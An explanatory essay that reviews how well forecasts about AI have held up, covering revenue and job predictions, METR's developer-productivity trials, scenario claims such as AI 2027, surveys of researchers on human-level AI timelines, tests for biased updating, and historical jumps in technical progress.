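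Fewer employers cut staff than had planned to, but slow adoption doesn't explain the shortfall. Most of the expert panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

The deadlines for the most alarming job forecasts have not yet passed. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The expert panel's median forecast is that people with up to one year of experience will make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. But the panelists whose explanations the Forecasting Research Institute collected disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy was holding hiring down. Hiring figures can be used to check the forecast, but they won't resolve that disagreement.

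Cautious forecasts for the economy as a whole have been accurate so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and that it has had none. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* forecasts that data-centre construction will add only a fraction of one percent to US growth, too little to move it outside its normal range of 1.4% to 3.4%.

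### What developers expected from AI tools

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily at work, and METR tested their expectations in a randomised trial. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning researchers surveyed by METR predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

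The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but every group had predicted a speedup. Dubach (2026) points out that even after the trial, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. Willison, a software developer who reviewed the paper, notes that the developers differed in how much they had used such tools before, so inexperience may account for part of the slowdown.

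Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true gain from AI was probably larger, because the developers who benefited most tended to avoid the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks that barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Timekeeping also became unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an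 AI agent ran.

A forecast of a 20% speed-up was therefore wrong for early 2025 but may have been about right by the end of the year. The trials don't support a firmer conclusion, and measuring the effect will get harder as more developers refuse to work without AI. The first trial is still good evidence that users are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, yet many surveys of AI's effect on productivity rely on their impressions.

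### Help with biology

Experts have underestimated how soon AI could help people with biology. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI would not cross one important capability threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

The AI Digest respondents made a similar mistake. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued, probably correctly, that models would struggle to come up with anything truly novel. But the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated that ability. They gave a 60% chance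 to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to one for model autonomy, and both happened. However, OpenAI sets all three ratings for its own models, so they are not independent evidence.

These forecasts of what AI can do erred in the same direction as the forecasts of test scores. The institute's participants also judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Nobody can check that judgment yet, and the early crossing of the threshold does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

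### From capability to effect

Several things have to happen before an AI system's ability changes how people work or live. The system must be reliable enough to save more work than checking its output requires. People have to adopt it, and where the law restricts the activity, regulators have to permit it. Organisations often also have to spend money on equipment, training and reorganisation before the tool is of much use.

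Reliability is easy to overrate because small error rates compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The same arithmetic applies to the whole chain from capability to effect. If a forecaster is certain of the capability and gives each of the four conditions an 80% chance of being met by some date, given that the earlier ones have been, the chance of the effect is 41%. A forecaster who considers only reliability will put it at 80%.

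In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. As of 2026, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software can now detect many conditions in scans, but regulators must approve each product for particular uses, someone has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, and radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

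Carmakers were similarly overoptimistic. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for commercial ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford gave up on its driverless venture in 2022, and no company has come near a million robotaxis. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers without a driver in several US cities in 2026. Driverless service arrived years later than forecast and spread city by city. People remember these forecasts because they failed, so they illustrate how forecasters can go wrong but provide little evidence of how often they do.

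Adoption can stall even when a product works. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people shop through ChatGPT, produced underwhelming results in a pilot with Walmart, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Walmart then had more success with an assistant inside its own app. About half of the app's users have tried the assistant, and their orders are worth 35% more than other customers' orders, although this may be because keen shoppers are more likely to try it.

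In programming the bottleneck is often the rest of the job. Dubach puts the writing of code at 25% to 35% of software development. If a task takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the new total is:

new time = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

If coding takes 30% of development time (*s* = 30%) and becomes twice as fast, total development time falls to 85% of what it was. If coding took no time, the total would still be 70%. A forecaster who expects software to appear twice as fast because AI has doubled coding speed has ignored the time developers spend on other work.

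Forecasters can also assume obstacles that don't exist. Programmers need no licence to use AI, can test the code it writes, and can start within minutes. You and Bye think that coding agents reaching a critical level of ability in late 2025 may explain the burst of revenue in 2026. Revenue also arrives early, since customers pay as soon as they start using a product, long before their employers reorganise work around it. This would explain why forecasts for the same period were too low for revenue and too high for job cuts.

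The Forecasting Research Institute and several universities collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters. In the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about the economic effects accounted for most of the difference between experts, so better forecasts of AI progress would leave most of their dispute unresolved.

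### Two scenarios, claim by claim

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 as a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. In 2025 he and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a longer and more heavily researched scenario. Neither gives a probability for each claim, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, but readers can check which claims came true. Nardo (2026) grades them on this basis in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. The table combines those grades with Todd's revenue figures.

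| Scenario | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Chatbots learn to reason in written notes, then become agents | Held up |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | By 2023, revenue can pay for training runs of $100 million or more | Held up |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5×10²⁵ operations | Held up |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Held up |
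| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Held up |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | AI propaganda surges | Much weaker than forecast |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | AI persuasion shifts people's political views | Kokotajlo: "probably just wrong" |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The internet splits into separate ideological systems | Did not happen |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Did not happen as forecast |
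| *AI 2027* | The top AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Too low: about $65 billion |
| *AI 2027* | China centralises its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026 | Did not happen |

The technical claims were more accurate than the political and cultural ones. The political and cultural claims that failed all predicted too much change. According to Second Thoughts, one author has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

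Observer reports that *AI 2027*'s authors judged in February 2026 that overall progress had reached about two-thirds of the speed in the scenario. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. According to Observer, the scenario correctly predicted that agents would do well at research and coding while consumer products lagged. The authors initially put company valuations at only 44% of the forecast pace, but one of them later told a Second Thoughts reader that valuations were about on trend.

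Nardo attributes the pattern to method. Kokotajlo and others forecast AI capabilities well by taking trends on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the implications were strange, and no such graph exists for how a government will respond to AI. That is plausible, but the claims also differ in other ways. "China centralises its laboratories by mid-2026" requires one government to make a particular decision by a deadline, whereas almost any of many companies could have brought about the age of the AI assistant. Nardo also chose and classified the claims after the outcomes were known. The contrast is suggestive, but eleven claims from two overlapping sets of authors can't establish a general rule.

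### Whether AI is overhyped

Revenue figures are strong evidence against the claim that few customers will pay for AI, which is sometimes what people mean when they call it overhyped. Even AI Digest's respondents, who expected more from AI than most people, forecast only about half of the actual revenue. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The benchmark results fit his claim about impressiveness, but the growth in revenue is hard to reconcile with his claim about usefulness.

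Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, not how much they benefit. The developers in METR's first trial would presumably have paid for tools that were slowing them down. Companies may also spend heavily on experiments they later abandon. The longer customers keep paying, the less likely it is that such mistakes explain the revenue, and combined revenue has at least tripled every year since 2023.

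The totals are also small compared with the economy. You and Bye put the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly a thousandth of world output. That is enormous for companies so young, but two years of record growth can still have no visible effect on national output. It can therefore be true both that AI has barely changed the economy and that no business of this size has grown faster.

You and Bye describe two ways to interpret AI revenue growth in 2026. It may be a spurt that fades as coding agents saturate their market, much as OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold in 2024 after the first rush to ChatGPT. Or each new level of ability may open a new market before the last one is full. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but they warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to treat this as a slowdown. If revenue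 tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. This calculation, which they don't offer as a forecast, shows that growth must slow within that time unless AI reshapes the whole economy.

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $284 billion in 2030, and the investor Jim Chanos suggested that its projections were perhaps "just guesses", The Information reports. Reaching that total requires growth of about 85% a year, well below OpenAI's recent pace. But OpenAI expects $102 billion of the 2030 revenue to come from advertising, where it is already behind its own forecast.

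## Forecast dates for human-level AI

Most forecasts of revenue and test scores resolve within a few years, but a forecast of when AI will match people at every kind of work can take decades. People have been making such forecasts since the 1950s. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Machines had not reached either level by the forecast dates.

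These predictions weren't typical even then. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 researchers on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Their median answer was about 50 years, far longer than Simon or Minsky had predicted.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in a larger collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever the decade. They also tested whether people expect AI just in time to benefit from it themselves. They compared each predicted date with the year in which the person could expect to die, because a count of people who place AI within their own lifetime would include any 40-year-old who says "twenty years". They found no cluster of predicted dates just before the person's expected death.

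They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, traced this result to a data-processing error, and both authors agreed. The collection of predictions is also biased in a way that no analysis can correct, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in two centuries or never.

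### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone in a defined group. AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026. The surveys use two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" exists when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each milestone.

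| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for AI to perform every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Most of that change came between the 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey, after it. The date for every occupation moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier.

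The gap between the two columns is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come close. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may have led them to give later dates.

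The form of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance by certain years. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was probably still genuine, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave for both forms combined.

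The answers differ even more for occupations. In the raw data published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent asked to name a year gave a 50% chance within 70 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

Anyone who quotes a single date from these surveys is therefore choosing one question over another. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks has received far more publicity than the date for occupations, which is decades later. When he pooled both questions and took the median respondent, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The researchers disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter giving more than 60%.

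AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities instead of taking the median, so a minority with extreme answers can affect the forecast even for distant dates. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents gave it almost no chance however far ahead they looked.

Low response rates add some uncertainty. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at conferences. In 2023 the response rate was 15%, and Grace and colleagues found no sign that people with unusual views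 were much more likely to respond. Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so most of the forecasts are quick judgements, though by people who know the technology well.

### An open mathematics problem

AI may already have reached one of the surveys' distant milestones. AI Impacts asks when AI will be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. VentureBeat reported that the answer in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024 it was about 2054, according to Todd. The date for mathematics moved about four years later, while the date for AI outdoing people at every task moved five years earlier. That put the mathematics date 12 years after the date for every task, although a machine that outdid people at every task would presumably outdo mathematicians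 too.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. The problem is whether these equations always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Todd writes that, as of late October, nobody has formally validated the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so the broader forecast may have failed even if this proof contains an error.

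If the proof holds, researchers who expected to wait about 30 years waited less than two. That would be surprising, but it wouldn't contradict their forecast. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, and considers it equally likely in each year until it happens, gives it about a 4% chance of happening in the first 21 months. This is also a single question, and its outcome isn't independent of the high scores on mathematics benchmarks that forecasters also failed to expect.

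Some people gave much higher chances. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the summer of 2025, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

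### The dates given in 2026

Recent forecasts of human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the second half of the century, but they concern different events. The table compares them.

| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
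| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a long conversation test and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes an easier set of tests, with no physical task | August 2028 |

The panel's definition is demanding. The AI system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation.

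The condition "if it happens before 2100" makes the date earlier than it would otherwise be. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the event will happen by then, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8 = 0.625). Under the condition, the experts put the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057 without it. This figure is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

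The panel's date is 2050, later than the 2042 date from AI Impacts, even though the panel's event leaves out physical work and should therefore come sooner. The panel also requires a commercial product and agreement among panelists, which would cause some delay, but the two groups may simply hold different views.

An online poll that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026 defined artificial general intelligence more loosely, as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22.3% said that it already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A poll this small is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but under the panel's definition, few respondents could have said that it already exists.

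*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, forecasts earlier milestones in more detail, with AI matching the best human programmers by March 2027. The authors considered this scenario the single most likely course of events, but Todd notes that their median dates were later. Lead author Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 when the scenario appeared and about 2030 by the end of 2025.

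The group has since raised its estimate of the pace of progress from about two-thirds of the scenario's speed to between 70% and 90%. If the pace stays constant, the old estimate would put the programming milestone in early 2028, and the new one puts it between mid-2027 and the end of that year.

The Metaculus median has also moved in both directions. It was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2026 it was October 2032, so the crowd placed the event about six years ahead in both 2025 and 2026.

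The expert panel had not previously forecast a date for the same event, but in spring 2026 it repeated a question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their impact, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

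### Testing for bias before the event

Researchers can look for errors in these forecasts before human-level AI arrives. A rational forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, so only new information should change it. That information can raise or lower the forecast, but the forecaster should not expect it to do either on average. If forecasters can reliably predict that next year's probability will be higher, they should raise it today, so a predictable drift is a sign of bias.

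This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as human-level AI by 2050, and not to the median date. Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%. The median date is then always 20 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without human-level AI. This looks like the habit that Armstrong and Sotala found, but the forecaster may be rational.

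The probability of arrival by a fixed date, by contrast, falls with each year that AI does not arrive. The forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AI will arrive within 20 years. After a year without it, the chance of arrival by the original deadline is 48.2%. But there was also a 3.4% chance that AI would arrive during that year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of the two cases, weighted by their chances, is still 50%. Someone who looks back from a world without AI sees only the small declines. Sixty years of repeated "twenty years away" forecasts would count against the forecaster's belief, though not decisively, since it implies a one-in-eight chance that AI would still not have arrived.

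Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test that can find errors even when forecasts don't drift in one overall direction. Their paper, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), compares how far a probability *p* moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes:

movement = the sum of all (new *p* − old *p*)²

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty, *p* − *p*², is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. On average, a rational forecaster's total movement, the sum of squared steps, equals the total reduction in uncertainty. This is because a rational forecast has no predictable drift, so the average new *p* equals the old *p*. The average new *p*² exceeds the old *p*² by the average squared step, so uncertainty falls by that amount on average.

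For example, suppose a rational forecaster starts at 50% and good news raises the forecast to 70%. The next piece of news is equally likely to raise it to 90% or return it to 50%. Each step adds 0.2² = 0.04 to movement, whichever way the second one goes, for a total of 0.08. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and ends at either 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17. It has also fallen by 0.08 on average, even though the event has not yet resolved.

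Another forecaster might overreact to the first piece of news and go straight from 50% to 90%. Half the time the second piece of news supports that figure and the forecast stays there, and the other half the forecast goes back to 50%. Movement averages 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24, three times the reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster who underreacts might go from 50% to only 60%, and then to 90% or 50%. Movement averages 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, which is less than the reduction of 0.08. This forecaster's next change is also predictably upward on average, because the average of 90% and 50% is 70%, ten points above the current forecast of 60%.

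If AI forecasters underreact to progress, their forecasts should look like the last example, with many small revisions in the same direction. The AI Impacts surveys seem to fit this pattern, since the date for every task moved earlier three times in a row. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

The record of forecasts also depends on which survey it starts with and which question it tracks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. That is almost the same as AI Impacts' latest date of 2042, although the earlier survey used a less demanding definition. The record for individual milestones is also mixed. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for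 15 of 18 milestones were later in 2023 than in 2016.

Surveying more groups of forecasters adds little evidence, because they all follow the same news and their revisions are as correlated as benchmark scores. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and could have moved thousands of forecasts at once. The size of a revision also doesn't show whether forecasters overreacted, since a large surprise should cause a large change.

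Augenblick and Rabin's test therefore needs many series of forecasts about events that depend on different news, and they applied it to large collections of forecasts by individuals, betting markets and computer models. Forecasts of human-level AI are a few series about one event. Repeating the question to the same expert panel avoids the problem of comparing different people. The experts' revisions varied, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one point on the scale, 11% lowering it by more than one point, and 74% staying within one point. But all 264 experts were exposed to the same nine months of AI news.

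## Sudden jumps in technical progress

People who call technical progress sudden may mean steady exponential growth, an increase in the growth rate, or a discontinuity, which is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The table gives an invented example of each, for a quantity that at first doubles every year.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
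|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster growth after year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Discontinuity in year 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |

Yearly doubling can feel sudden because more than half of the total rise comes in the last year, but anyone who extends the trend will forecast every value correctly. If growth speeds up to quadrupling after year 3, forecasts from the old trend are one year behind in year 4, two in year 5 and three in year 6. After a one-time jump worth ten years of progress, they stay ten years behind. Whether the gap grows or stays constant therefore helps distinguish a new growth rate from a single jump. In year 4, a forecaster who expected 8 and sees 16 can't yet tell a small jump from the start of faster growth.

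### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It began with about ninety suggestions, many from personal contacts or replies on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the power of explosives.

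AI Impacts measured how many years early each advance came, given the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Only five years have passed, so the record came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted an advance more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and one at least 100 years early as a large discontinuity.

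It found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many were in poorly documented trends. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of more than a thousand years of progress, perhaps only because the researchers knew so little about earlier machines. Only 14 of the large jumps clearly broke with a well-established trend, and ten events accounted for all of them. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of these 14 jumps. In the average trend they made up 14% of all progress, so most progress came in smaller steps.

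AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper bound for technology in general. That figure is also the share of trends that jumped at any point in the period studied, which was thousands of years for some trends. The average trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one in any ten years. Nine of the ten events have happened since 1850, so including long stretches of ancient history makes this rate too low for an ordinary modern technology. The choice of trends makes it too high, and it's unclear which effect is larger.

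The count also depends on which curve researchers expect a trend to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not continue along the hyperbola, and according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), about forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a larger ship.

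Some of the jumps were predictable. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, which would have put it six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners, but it could not cross the Atlantic. By the time an aeroplane first crossed non-stop, in 1919, 16 years of improvement had made it about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped. Anyone following the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this. Nuclear weapons were harder to predict from a trend. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

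Other jumps began periods of faster growth. Until the late 1980s, the highest temperature at which any material was superconducting (carrying electricity without resistance) rose by about 0.4 degrees Celsius a year. A new ceramic then raised the record by as much as the old trend would have in 140 years, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts counted jumps but not changes in growth rate, so its work provides no base rate for those changes.

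AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, which it defined as jumps of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, and found none in its two AI trends. The first trend was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The second was image recognition, which AlexNet, a neural network, transformed in 2012, although there were only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. Ten years is a very demanding threshold in a fast-moving field. A ten-year jump is a rise of about 22% for a quantity that grows by 2% a year, but a thousandfold rise for one that doubles every year. AI can therefore surprise nearly everyone without a discontinuity.

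### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. By September 2026, this faster rate had put AI a little over two years ahead of the old trend, far short of a ten-year jump.

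METR's time horizons also started growing faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates are closer to four months. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 64 if it doubles every four months and about 11 if it doubles every seven, so a forecast based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of about six.

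The rarity of discontinuities was therefore no reason to expect AI progress to return to its old pace, although Todd and other forecasters thought in early 2025 that it might.

Both measures have limits. The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it is built from, and a point has no meaning outside the scale. Epoch AI also used the same data to date the change and to measure the speed-up, which makes a difference between the two periods easier to find. METR's tasks are too short for the newest models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and a correction in March 2026 reduced recent values by up to 20%. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026.

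A new benchmark has no earlier trend. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports a best score of 0.5% at release, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. The log-odds of success rose at about the same monthly rate in both intervals, as they would under fast, steady growth, even though the scores seem to leap abruptly. With only three scores, the first close to zero, this is weak evidence of a steady rate.

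The September score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Comparing the July score with the higher figure gives a rise of 70 points, of which 37 came from the harness.

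### When the metric makes the jump

A pass-or-fail score can make steady improvement look abrupt, because the score may stay near zero and then rise sharply. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and passes only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.1% of the time. At 70% accuracy per digit it passes 3% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%.

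Other researchers had reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric can create such jumps. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps turned into smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

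Jason Wei, one of the researchers who reported the jumps, replied that the pass-or-fail score is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) presented evidence against the argument itself. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under metrics that gave partial credit. The choice of metric thus explains many apparent jumps, but probably not all.

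A forecaster who tracks only the pass rate will see a long run of failures and tend to predict more of them. Accuracy on the separate steps gives earlier warning of a jump, as the range of aircraft did before 1919.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for expecting much faster progress is that AI systems could take over AI research and build better successors, which would then do the research even faster. People call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion, but their definitions differ. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, it meant technological progress becoming more than ten times as fast in under five years because AI does most research and development. According to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 53% of respondents thought this was at least 50% likely.

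In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The forecasters also gave estimates on the assumption that tests showed AI doing better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median then rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed faster AI progress. There were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude,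 so another group could easily have produced different medians.

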